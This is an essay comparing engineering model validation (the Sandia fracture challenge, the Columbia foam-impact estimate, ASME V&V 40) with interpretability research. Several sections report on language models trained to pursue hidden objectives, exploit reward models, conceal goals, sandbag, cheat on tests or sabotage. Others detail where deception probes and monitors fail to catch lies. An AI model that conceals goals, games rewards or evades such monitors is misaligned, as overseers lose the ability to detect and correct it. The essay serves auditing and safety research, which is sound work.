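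Testing heads as a group can hide interactions among them. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) found that some candidate function-vector heads in three Pythia networks support the right answer while others oppose it, and that the same head can support it in one task and oppose it in another. The group's total effect may be small because two large, opposing effects cancel. Researchers should ablate the two kinds separately before combining them with anything else.

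A natural next step would be to test a model on prompts that require two known circuits at once. Name completion and the Greater-Than task both use induction heads, so researchers could write passages that call for a later year and then the right name. They could use the two published explanations to predict how ablating a shared head would affect each answer, then check the predictions. Nobody seems to have done this, even in GPT-2 small.

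Other experiments could test how well results from small networks predict results in larger ones. Using networks with the same design and training data, researchers could measure an effect at 160 million and 410 million parameters, publish a predicted range for 1.4 billion, and then check it. The errors would show how quickly such predictions go wrong as size increases, and engineers would like to know the same about the levels of their validation hierarchies. Repeating this with grown or looped networks would show whether the errors depend on how the network was built. Training copy-suppressed networks at several sizes would show whether the claim that networks can learn tasks without many induction heads holds across those sizes.

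Researchers could not test every combination. A hundred known circuits would make 4,950 pairs, before counting groups of three. Nuclear engineers face a similar problem with reactor accidents, so they rank physical effects by their importance to the accident in question and study the highest-ranked ones. Interpretability researchers could start with pairs of circuits that share heads or work on the same prompts, where interactions are most likely. The ranking would miss interactions between circuits that nobody has found yet, and would be of little use if large networks do not divide into separate parts at all.

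## The hidden-objective audit and blind prediction

A model may match an experiment because it is right or because somebody adjusted it until it matched. Engineers call this adjustment calibration, and they don't count the resulting match as validation.

The tapered beam shows why. Its predicted tip deflection was 14.24 mm, of which 12.98 mm came from bending and 1.26 mm from the give in the wall, while the tests averaged 15.36 mm. An engineer could close the gap by making the wall's spring about 1.9 times as soft, or by making the material about 8 percent less stiff. Both adjusted models would match the test average exactly. But with the beam clamped so firmly that the wall could not give, the model with the softer wall would predict 12.98 mm and the model with the less stiff material 14.10 mm, so it would take a new test, such as this one, to show which adjustment was right.

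Setting data aside for validation helps, but an engineer who has seen the data may still favour the mesh or material law that matches them. Engineers may also leave disappointing comparisons unpublished. A *blind* prediction, in which engineers commit to an answer before they see the result, tests their judgement and documentation as well as their equations.

### Thirteen teams and a steel plate

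In May 2012, Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, invited engineers to predict how a steel plate would tear. The plate was about 3 mm thick, with a blunt notch (A) cut into one edge and three holes (B, C and D) near the notch's tip. A machine would slowly pull the notch open until a crack reached the opposite edge (E). Nobody had studied a plate of this shape before.

Thirteen teams took part and had four months. Sandia gave them data from stretching tests on four strips of the same steel and tearing tests on three cracked samples, along with images of the metal's grain and drawings with manufacturing tolerances. Using any method they liked, the teams had to predict the crack's route and the force and notch opening at which it would start, then start again from the first hole it reached. They could also give upper and lower bounds. Sandia tested the plates only after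 issuing the challenge, so that the experimenters would not know the answer either.

In the main laboratory, nine of ten plates cracked from the notch to hole D, then to hole C and the far edge. The tenth cracked straight from the notch to hole C. Two other laboratories tested three plates each, and each saw both routes. In the table, a prediction counts as right if it fell within the scatter of the tests for the route the team predicted.

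| Quantity | Teams that got it right |
|---|---|
| Route of the crack | All 13 predicted one of the two observed routes |
| Force at the first crack | Nearly all |
| Notch opening at the first crack | Only a few |
| Force at the second crack | 7 |
| Notch opening at the second crack | 1 |

The force at the first crack was easy to predict because the plate was stretching at a nearly constant force by then, so a team could be badly wrong about when the crack would start and still get the force right. No team got everything right. The team that did best on these quantities missed a long plateau in the force before the final crack. Another team predicted the plateau but not the opening at the second crack. The two teams used quite different rules for when metal fails.

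The organisers then looked for the causes of the errors. In *The Sandia Fracture Challenge*, Kramer, Boyce and colleagues attribute the two routes to small differences in hole position. Only one of the main laboratory's ten plates had its holes within tolerance, and that was the plate that cracked straight to hole C. No team had varied the plate's dimensions in its blind predictions, although the drawings gave the tolerances. The teams also lacked data on how the steel fails in shear (when one part slides past another), which is how it tore between the notch and hole D. None had checked whether a finer mesh would change its prediction.

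Teams also made much simpler mistakes, misreading the questions or copying numbers wrongly, and the organisers concluded that such slips could outweigh any errors in the physics. Sandia made a mistake too when it defined the start of a crack as a 0.1 mm crack visible on the surface, because the cracks began inside the metal with an audible pop and often surfaced many seconds later.

For the second challenge, in 2014, Sandia gave the teams shear test data and the measured dimensions of the plates, and the predictions matched the tests better overall than in the first. In the third, which used a 3D-printed steel part with internal cavities, every team correctly predicted the crack's route. Kramer and colleagues still found clerical errors, and the teams had no common method for bounding their predictions.

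### The network with a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks and colleagues, describes a different kind of blind test that Anthropic held in 2025. Researchers trained a version of the chatbot Claude to pursue a secret objective, and four other teams tried to discover it. As with planted circuits, the organisers knew the answer because they had trained it into the model, but this test concerned the behaviour of a whole network, the level at which interpretability has the least evidence.

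The secret objective was to get high scores from *reward models*, the automatic graders that rate a chatbot's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes two stages of training. In the first, the network learned from documents about a fictional University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, including one for chocolate in recipes and one against advice to see a doctor. In the second, the researchers trained it to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal why it did so.

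In the original experiment, researchers trained the network on 47 preferences and held out five to see whether it had learned a general objective or only 47 separate habits. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure on the open model Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Training on most of the preferences also made the network act more often on the five held-out ones, which supports the idea of a general objective.

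According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three of the four teams had the network's weights and a sample of its training data. The fourth could only send the network messages and read its replies. The first three teams found the objective, and the fourth failed despite extensive efforts.

This result doesn't show that interpretability tools caused the three teams' success, because those teams also had training data. Even the sparse autoencoder depended on those data, since the researchers had trained it partly on the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that in a later version of the game, AI agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on those documents and failed with one trained on other text. They worry that such an autoencoder may be little more than a complicated way to search for incriminating documents.

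Questioning the network worked occasionally. Training had taught it to hide its objective when it spoke as the assistant, so researchers had it write the user's next message. This revealed something about the reward models in 1.2 percent of attempts, compared with 11.4 percent when the network completed a third-person description of the assistant. Even 1.2 percent could be enough for an auditor who collects thousands of samples and recognises the important ones. But in Sheshadri and colleagues' replication, both methods almost never worked once the network had been trained to resist questioning.

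AI agents can play this game repeatedly because they start afresh each time, whereas people know the answer after playing once. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, data-search and interpretability tools found the objective in 13 percent of runs. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42 percent. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agents, so the scores partly reflect calibration, and they warn that the results may be unrepresentative.

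Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to separate how much the network's internals help an audit from how much its training data helps. They built a *natural-language autoencoder*, in which one language model describes a network's activity in words and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. They trained it on general text without the invented documents. Agents that used it could identify the objective without access to training data, while a sparse autoencoder trained on similar general text did not reliably help. But when agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, searching alone worked well and the natural-language autoencoder added nothing.

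This is the best evidence from the game that reading a network's internals can replace reading its training data. It comes from one network, and the new tool started as a copy of that network, so the tool already contained some knowledge of the fictional study. Reward models were also absent from the tool's output when the researchers applied it to a later layer.

### Benchmarks with many planted behaviours

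Auditing one hidden objective can't show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 networks from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either documents about it or conversations that demonstrated it. They then used two methods to train the networks not to confess.

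An AI agent investigated each network 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of a run it made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised the rate to 58.0 percent without needing access to the network's internals. It used another language model to write many varied openings and showed the agent how the network continued them.

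Tools that read or alter a model's internals had mixed results. The table gives their average effect compared with chat alone, and the results of the text-continuation tool. KTO, the stricter of the two methods for training models not to confess, also penalises answers that reveal the behaviour.

| Behaviour planted with | Training against confession | Average effect of tools that use internals | Text-continuation tool |
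|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation of discreet answers | +6.7 points | 86.6% success |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points | 82.6% success |
| Demonstrations | Imitation of discreet answers | +0.9 points | Modest gain |
| Demonstrations | KTO | −3.8 points | At most 2.1 points above chat |

Access to internals helped noticeably only in the networks that were easiest to audit. In one of these, which was sceptical of AI regulation, sparse autoencoder features raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, while generating many openings raised it to 15 in 16. In another network, which cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features for the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about code and missed the cheating. The tools might have scored higher with an agent that used its evidence better, so these scores measure the agent as well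 as the tools.

Other blind tests have included normal networks to check for false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team built two networks that deliberately underperformed on tests and three that did not. A second team, which didn't know which were which, classified only one of the five correctly at first, and two after it was allowed to retrain them, according to a summary of the paper. Labelling all five normal would have been correct for three. Sparse autoencoders and some other tools looked promising afterwards, but the researchers already knew which networks were underperforming, so they say these results are not strong evidence that the tools would have worked in the blind test.

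Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report a better result in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an AI agent identified three networks that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. However, the three networks had not been trained to hide their sabotage.

### Whether planted behaviours are easier to find

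Researchers deliberately gave all these networks their behaviours through extra training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small and readable part of a network's activity, whereas a behaviour that developed naturally might be more spread out. A tool that works well on planted behaviours could therefore fail on natural ones.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested tools on natural behaviours. In one case, the language model Gemma-3-27B was explaining code with a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the function actually returns 2 to 11. Renaming the inputs "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30, so the names "max" and "min" had apparently misled the model.

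The researchers collected thousands of behaviours and turned many of the experiments into prediction questions. An AI agent read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated the probability that the change would alter the behaviour. Some agents could also query a tool that reads the network's activity, but none could run the experiment.

None of the three tools helped, including sparse and natural-language autoencoders. The result was the same with two networks and three families of agents, and an overnight search for better ways to use the tools did not change it. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt in question, but almost never linked them. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions made the causal link explicit for only 0.6 percent of the changes that affected behaviour.

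This supports the objection, since similar tools had helped with planted behaviours. But the tasks also differ because an auditor searches for something hidden in a network, while these agents could see the behaviour and knew which possible cause they were being asked about. Karvonen and colleagues add that most of the behaviours were simple, and that more sophisticated ones might be easier to read with the tools.

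Tools have also helped with problems that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated with the natural-language autoencoder, which led them to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. Because this was a case study rather than a blind test, it gives no success rate.

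Planted behaviours may also be harder to find than natural ones, because researchers often train the networks to hide them. AuditBench planted the same behaviours in networks using different training methods, and the average success rate across tools ranged from 51.3 percent for the easiest kind of network to 22.2 percent for the hardest. A single score on planted behaviours is therefore poor evidence about natural ones. A fairer test would give auditors an early version of a network with a natural fault that its developers had already traced, such as the language switching, and withhold the explanation until the auditors had submitted theirs.

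### Predictions registered in advance

Researchers can find a hidden objective without explaining which components produce it. They can test a proposed mechanism by using it to predict something new. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that such predictions are the strongest form of evaluation, because the results count for or against the researchers' understanding.

Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposes a procedure called Predict–Intervene–Validate. The three steps are:

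1. *Predict*. Derive a prediction from the mechanism and register the test before generating the test data. Then apply it to networks that played no part in developing the idea.
2. *Intervene*. Change the supposed mechanism by different amounts, with controls for other explanations, and report the size of the effects.
3. *Validate*. Check whether the claim still holds under new conditions without adjusting any settings.

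Bugaud tried it on Elman networks, a simple design that reads a sequence one item at a time. The claim was about parts of a network's internal state that stay the same whatever the input. On 300 new networks, 97.8 percent of the cases the registered test flagged were correct, and it flagged 92.0 percent of the cases it should have. Interventions on the mechanism had the expected effect in all 393 trials, and the claim also held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale.

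Thirteen of the 15 hypotheses Bugaud considered failed to meet the registered thresholds. Reporting these failures makes the two successes more convincing, because readers can see how many hypotheses were tried and that the test was hard to pass. But Elman networks are much simpler than language models, so the results show that the procedure is practical but provide little evidence about whether language-model circuits would pass it.

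*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) comes closer to predicting the effects of ablations that nobody has run. Networks learned from the effects of interventions on their own parts, then predicted the effects of new ones. Seven of the nine main registered hypotheses passed. However, the method failed to recover synergy, where parts have an effect together that they don't have separately, and it did no better than a direct record of past results. A blind challenge therefore needs simple methods as baselines, since a good prediction may not require understanding the mechanism.

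### A blind challenge for circuit findings

A challenge for circuits could ask teams to predict the effect of ablating two heads together, after showing them the effect of ablating each one alone. Suppose that ablating head A lowers the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 0.3, and ablating head B lowers it by 0.5. Adding these gives 0.8, which anyone could predict without a circuit. A team that thinks each head backs up the other might predict 2.0, with a range of 1.6 to 2.4. If the measured drop is 1.8, the team's explanation predicted it much better than addition did. If the drop is 0.8, the explanation has failed, even though it fitted both earlier ablations.

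The organisers should also check that the explanations themselves improve the predictions. *Predictive Credit* (2026) does this for machine-learning experiments by giving a language model a true explanation, a false one or none. In one test with a known mechanism, the model's average prediction error was 3.8 percentage points with the true explanation, 6.4 with none and 8.2 with the false one. Organisers of a circuit challenge could ask outsiders to make predictions with the winning circuit, a circuit with its labels swapped, or no circuit.

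Keeping the answers secret would be harder than it was for Sandia, whose teams did not have the plates, because anyone with a network's weights can run an ablation in seconds. The organisers could withhold the weights and run a limited number of ablations for each team to use as calibration data. They could also have teams submit a fixed prediction method and apply it to networks trained after the deadline, much as Bugaud did.

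The Sandia challenges suggest other rules. The organisers should specify the ablation completely, including what replaces the missing activity and at which positions, because these choices can change the result a lot. Two groups should run it with separate code, in case one has a bug. The questions should cover ablations that ought to have no effect, and individual prompts as well as averages, so that no team can do well just by getting the easiest quantity right. The organisers should also save the network's activity from every run. Sandia could trace the two crack routes to misplaced holes because its staff had measured the plates before breaking them.

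## The Columbia foam-impact estimate, deception probes and use outside the tested range

A blind test shows how well a model predicts under the conditions of that test. People often need predictions for other conditions, sometimes quickly. In January 2003, while the space shuttle Columbia was in orbit, engineers had to judge whether it could return safely. Nobody had tested their main tool on debris anywhere near the size of the piece that had hit the shuttle.

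### What Crater predicted

About 82 seconds after launch on 16 January, a block of insulating foam came off Columbia's fuel tank and struck the left wing. Cameras on the ground recorded the strike but not the damage. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), engineers estimated the damage with Crater, an equation that dates from 1966 and at first described the pits that tiny meteoroids make. The later version calculates how deep debris will dig into the tiles that protect a shuttle's underside from heat:

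p = 0.0195 · (L/d)^0.45 · d · ρ^0.27 · (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) · ρₜ^(1/6))

Here p is the depth, L and d are the debris's length and diameter, ρ is its density and V its speed. V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S and ρₜ are the tile's strength and density. The number 0.0195 comes from experiments. Tripling both L and d triples the predicted depth, but the equation can't show whether real tiles behave that way.

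The board compared the tests behind Crater with the estimates for Columbia's foam:

| Variable | Range behind Crater | Columbia's foam |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2.0 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second |
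| Target | Single tiles of one material | Groups of tiles, some of another material |

The block had 400 times the volume of the largest test piece. Engineers had never tested larger pieces because they did not believe such debris could hit a shuttle. The engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had doubts about applying it to this foam.

Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this result because Crater had predicted deeper holes than small debris actually made in tests, and because it did not account for the tile's lower layer, which is denser and stronger than the rest. The first reason holds only if Crater would err in the same direction for a block 400 times larger. The second has a physical basis, but the engineers could not use Crater to estimate how much the stronger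 layer would reduce the hole's depth.

The front edge of the wing has panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a brittle heat-resistant material, instead of tiles. The engineers used a similar equation for these panels, which others had tested in 1984 with ice cylinders less than an inch across. It indicated that debris would break through a panel at any angle above 15 degrees. On one of its possible paths, the foam would hit a panel at 21 degrees. The engineers judged that it would not break through at that angle because foam is less dense than ice. Some were uncomfortable with this reasoning, but nobody analysed the panels in any other way.

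On 24 January the engineers briefed Don McCormack, the manager of the mission's engineering support room. They stressed that they did not know where the foam had hit and that the foam was hundreds of times larger than Crater's test pieces. An hour later McCormack briefed the mission's managers. In the transcript that Spaceflight Now reprinted, he calls Crater the engineers' "official evaluation tool" and says that there could be significant tile damage but that there was no sign of a burn-through. He mentions uncertainty about the foam's size, angle and point of impact, but not that the block was far outside Crater's tested range. The managers had already turned down the engineers' request for pictures of the wing. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

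On 7 July, investigators fired a 1.67-pound block of foam at 777 feet per second at a wing panel from the shuttle Atlantis. The foam broke a hole of about 16 by 16 inches, and Warwick reported in Flight International that the damage surprised the testers. An earlier shot at a different panel had left only a 5.5-inch crack.

The all-clear came from people who explained away Crater's alarming prediction. The accident doesn't show whether that prediction was accurate, because Crater was meant for tiles and the foam hit a panel. In both analyses, the reassuring conclusion depended on a judgement about how results from small debris would apply to a large block.

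### Checking whether a use lies inside the tested range

The *validation domain* is the range of conditions over which someone has compared a model with reality. The *domain of use* is the range over which people want its predictions. Where the domain of use extends beyond the validation domain, the model is extrapolating.

With two variables, anyone can check this by plotting speed against diameter. Crater's validation domain is a rectangle covering speeds up to 810 feet per second and diameters from 0.4 to 2.0 inches. Columbia's foam, at 700 feet per second and 6 inches, is directly above the rectangle. Its diameter is three times the upper limit, but its speed is within the domain, so checking only the speed would not have revealed the problem.

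The domain of use is an area rather than a point, because the engineers did not know the exact values. Melis, Pereira and colleagues, in *Columbia Accident Investigation and Return-to-Flight Effort*, give a speed range that works out to about 610 to 840 feet per second, so the area also extends slightly past the rectangle's right-hand edge.

Drawing a rectangle around the tests, with size on one axis and speed on the other, can make the tested range look larger than it is. If engineers had fired small pieces only at high speed and large ones only at low speed, their tests would lie along a diagonal. There would be no tests near a large, fast piece, even though its size and speed were each within the tested limits. Plotting the individual tests is safer because it shows these gaps.

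The sketch can also leave out a variable that matters. In the shot that cracked a panel, a corner of the block hit first. For the July shot, the investigators turned the gun barrel by 30 degrees so that a whole edge of the block struck the panel. The panels also differed, so the turn may not explain all the extra damage, but Crater has no term for the block's orientation.

### What physical theory adds

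At a given speed, kinetic energy is proportional to mass, whatever the size of the debris, so a block with 400 times the volume of a test piece of the same foam has 400 times the energy. The block in the July shot had about 21,000 joules, compared with about 53 for 3 cubic inches of that foam at the same speed. This calculation doesn't predict the hole, but it shows how far the shot was outside the range of the small tests.

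Theory also lets engineers learn about a large impact from small experiments. After the accident, researchers at NASA's Glenn Research Center and elsewhere measured how the foam deforms under load. Almost none of the panel material was available for testing, and their first description of it relied on limited data from years earlier. They used both sets of data in a simulation that divides the foam and the panel into small elements. Melis and colleagues report that its predictions agreed well with the July test.

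The theory in effect changes the axes of the sketch to how hard and how fast the material is squeezed at each point, because the simulation applies the same laws to every small element. A large block may lie inside the tested range on those axes even though its diameter is far outside the range tested. Experiments can sometimes show that an axis is unnecessary. The strike happened in very thin air, so the researchers fired foam cylinders both in a near vacuum and at normal pressure. The foam broke up differently, but the forces were nearly identical, so the full-scale tests did not need a vacuum.

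Physical theory needs validation as well. In the shot that cracked a panel, part of the panel failed at a lower stress than the simulation had predicted. In later tests, ice and one type of foam began to behave like fluids on impact, which made them harder to simulate. The board recommended that NASA develop and validate physics-based models of debris damage, and NASA later wrote a general standard for its simulations.

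### How researchers train a deception probe

A deception probe, like Crater, is a simple formula that people fit to easy cases and hope to use on harder ones. It takes the network's activations at one layer, h, and calculates

score = w · h + b

where the weights w and the constant b come from training. A high score is supposed to mean that the network is being deceptive. Probes are attractive because they cost almost nothing to run and might catch a lie that leaves no trace in the text.

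*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to train a deception probe. Researchers take about 200 statements of fact, such as one about the size of the blue whale, and present each to the network twice as the network's own reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. They record the activations as the network reads each statement, leaving out the last five tokens so that the probe can't simply learn whether the statement is true. Then they choose the weights that best separate the two sets of recordings. To score a new reply, they average over its tokens. They usually set the threshold so that the probe flags 1 percent of ordinary, honest replies.

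Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues introduced this recipe in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). As *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) explains, they trained the probe on deception that the network had been told to perform and tested it on situations where the network deceived without being told to, such as hiding insider trading. Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on such tests. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest reply, so guessing would give 0.5.

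The original paper also reported that the probe caught at least 96 percent of lies while flagging 1 percent of honest replies. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, while the paper described one average score per reply. After they corrected this, the share of lies caught on a role-playing test fell from 96 to 73.2 percent. Engineers do code verification first to catch this kind of mistake.

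Lies are probably rare in ordinary use, which would make most of the probe's alarms false even at the corrected figure. If 100 of 100,000 replies were lies, the probe would catch 73 of them and also flag 999 honest replies, so only about one alarm in 15 would be real.

### Other lies, other networks and longer tasks

Probes often do much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. Natarajan and colleagues tested the standard probe on ten datasets with the language model Gemma 2 9B. The average AUROC was 0.689, but individual scores ranged from 0.374, on lies about known facts, to 0.984. Probes trained on part of each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained the information, but the standard probe used the wrong direction.

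In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) examine a harder case from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies told by four open networks. A user asks a hazardous question, and the network denies knowing an answer that it has been shown to know. A standard probe on Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12, so it gave an honest reply a higher deception score than a lie 88 percent of the time. A similar probe on another layer usually ranked these lies above honest replies, but it flagged none of them at the usual threshold.

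Changing the threshold did not solve the problem. When Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 1 percent of the honest answers in each dataset, none of the six detectors caught half the lies on any of the four networks. They also show that wording can inflate a score. Nearly all the lies in response to hazardous questions are denials of knowledge, so a rule that flags every such denial, without reading any activations, has an AUROC of 0.916.

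Results on other networks depend on whether the network was prompted or trained to deceive. Cooney and colleagues trained separate probes for 31 networks and tested them on lies the networks were prompted to tell. The probes tended to work better on more capable networks. But on 13 networks trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, the standard probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, which suggests that the threshold transferred even worse than the ranking.

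Some departures from the training data harm a probe's performance much less. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained only on lies in English separated lies from honest replies perfectly in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. Probes may therefore be safe to use in languages they weren't trained on, at least for detecting simple lies.

Probes have achieved some of their best scores on long agent tasks. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained larger probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 kinds of source, then used them to detect agents working on a secret side task. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two sets of tasks, slightly above the best monitors that read only the agent's visible actions. Larger probes helped in some cases, such as on the language model Kimi K3, where they scored 0.98 compared with 0.89 for a set of linear probes.

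Hollinsworth and colleagues set the threshold for their catch rates using the honest steps in the test, which guaranteed a false-positive rate of 1 percent. An operator would have to set the threshold beforehand, on other data. Even at 1 percent per step, an honest task of 100 steps would have a 63 percent chance of causing at least one false alarm, if false alarms on different steps were independent.

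*AgentDecept* (2026) shows that a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many deceptive runs at low false-positive rates. Its probe for false statements by tool-using agents had an AUROC of 0.979, but caught 56.8 percent of the deceptive runs at a 2 percent false-positive rate and only 18.9 percent at 1 percent. The probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as that network processed transcripts from Gemini. It could therefore detect signs of deception in the text, but not information present only inside Gemini.

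Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested eight networks with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues' work. Their probes scored between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, so broader training data and larger probes can extend the range over which probes work. But a much simpler method, asking the network whether it had been truthful and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no", did about as well.

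One of these networks steered business customers towards a fictional cloud company and denied doing so. The probe caught 94 percent of the false denials, at a 2 percent false-positive rate, when the system prompt said the user was a business customer, but only 2 percent when it said the user had a free account. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the network may not believe it has this goal when it talks to free users. In that case the denial would not be a lie by their definition, but an auditor who tested the network only with a free account would still miss the goal.

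### The variables in a probe's validation domain

The table describes the standard recipe's training conditions in the way the board described Crater's tests, next to uses that would fall outside them.

| Variable | Standard training | A use outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of lie | Pretending to be deceptive about simple facts | Denying knowledge or hiding a goal |
| Source of the lie | An instruction in the prompt | Training |
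| Network and layer | One layer of one network | A retrained version of the same network |
| Author of the reply | The researchers | The network itself |
| Length | One sentence | A task with hundreds of steps |
| System prompt | Two fixed instructions | Different instructions for each customer |
| Honest replies used to set the threshold | Answers to ordinary requests | Fiction and role-play, which probes often flag |

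Researchers should also test combinations of these variables, since a probe may work under each change separately but fail under two together. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tests probes on three kinds of lie from Liars' Bench that they were not trained on. It uses four networks, but the benchmark has data for only eight of the 12 combinations of network and lie type. A network's ability to recognise that it is being tested could be another variable.

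Deception probes are most comparable to Crater in their errors. The engineers expected Crater to overestimate damage because it had done so in small tests. A researcher might similarly expect a probe to miss some unfamiliar lies but still rank most of them above honest replies. The AUROC of 0.12 shows that the direction of a probe's error can change outside the tested range, so that it ranks most lies below honest replies.

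Probes are much easier to test than wing panels. NASA had few spare panels and could fire at each one only once, while a researcher can score thousands of new replies in an afternoon. But everyone could agree that the panel had a hole in it, while whether a reply is a lie depends on what the network believes, and the labels can be wrong. In another part of Liars' Bench, Cooney and colleagues had an AI model check the answer key, and its judgement differed from the key in 34 percent of the cases labelled as lies.

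Probes also have no equivalent of the laws that let engineers extend small tests to a large block. An equivalent would have to explain why different kinds of lie should change a network's activity in the same way. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) expects simpler kinds of deception to rely on separate mechanisms. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions that carry information about deception, depending on the network. *Rift* found more in common across languages and types of network, but that observed pattern is not a reason to expect the same for an untested kind of lie.

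### Why distance is harder to measure for text

Six inches is three times 2 inches, but texts have no comparable scale. In Al Zami and colleagues' data for Llama, 78 lies and 112 honest replies consist of exactly the same sentence, "I do not know the answer," so the distance between a lie and an honest reply can be zero. An English sentence and its Russian translation have almost no letters in common, but *Rift*'s probe treated them alike.

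Researchers could instead measure distance between activations, since these are numbers. But the networks that Hollinsworth and colleagues studied have between 2,048 and 8,192 activations per token at each layer, and checking whether each one falls within its range in the training data is of little use with so many variables. Suppose a new input has a 99 percent chance of being within range on any one variable. If the variables were independent, it would be within range on two variables 98 percent of the time, but on all of 500 variables less than 1 percent of the time. Real activations are not independent, so this calculation exaggerates the problem, but a strict check would still reject many harmless inputs. Most of the differences it found might also have nothing to do with lying.

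A more practical method is to leave out one kind of lie at a time, train on the rest, and record how far the score falls. Researchers would then know how large the errors have been on unfamiliar lies, though not how unfamiliar the next one will be. They should report the full range of scores as well as the average. Natarajan and colleagues' standard probe averaged 0.689 across ten kinds of lie, but the scores ran from 0.374 to 0.984, so someone using it on an eleventh kind has little reason to expect the average.

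## Interpretability evidence in a release decision, graded as engineers grade simulations

A deception probe can be accurate enough to help staff choose which transcripts to read but far too unreliable to show that a network is safe to release. Engineers have the same problem with simulations, so they have written procedures for determining how much evidence a particular use requires and how much they have. Researchers could use these procedures to grade the interpretability findings that AI companies now publish alongside new networks.

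### Starting from the decision

ASME published V&V 40 in 2018 for simulations of medical devices. Its other standards explain how to carry out V&V, while ASME presents this one as a way to determine "how much" of it a simulation needs. The engineer takes six steps:

1. *State the question of interest*. This is the decision that someone has to make. In a seminar on the standard, CompBioMed advises wording it without reference to the simulation.
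2. *Define the context of use*. The engineer says what the simulation will contribute to the answer, and what other evidence there will be.
3. *Assess the model risk*. This combines the simulation's influence on the decision with the consequences of a wrong decision.
4. *Set credibility goals*. The engineer decides how rigorous to be on each of 13 factors. Five concern verification, six concern validation, and two concern how relevant the validation is to the intended use.
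5. *Do the work and judge it*. If the evidence falls short, the engineer can run more tests, improve the simulation or give it a smaller part in the decision.
6. *Document the evidence*.

For each factor, the engineer lists possible activities from least to most rigorous. To compare a simulation with an experiment, for example, they could look at the two curves side by side, calculate the difference between them, or calculate both the difference and its uncertainty. A higher model risk calls for a more rigorous choice. The US Food and Drug Administration has based its own guidance on V&V 40, and according to the consultancy RegDesk, a company that sets a goal below the level of risk has to justify it.

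VVUQ 40.1 (ASME, 2026) illustrates the procedure with a tibial tray, the metal part of an artificial knee that sits on the shin bone. Manufacturers make each tray in several sizes, and engineers use the simulation to find the size most likely to break, so that a laboratory can load that one repeatedly to test whether it does. NAFEMS's *Assessing Computational Model Credibility Using a Risk-Based Framework* (2020) describes an earlier version of the example, in which the simulation predicts the peak stress in each size.

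The physical test determines whether the trays are strong enough, so the simulation has limited influence. But if the simulation leads the laboratory to test the wrong size, a strong tray could pass while a weaker one goes on sale and breaks inside a patient.

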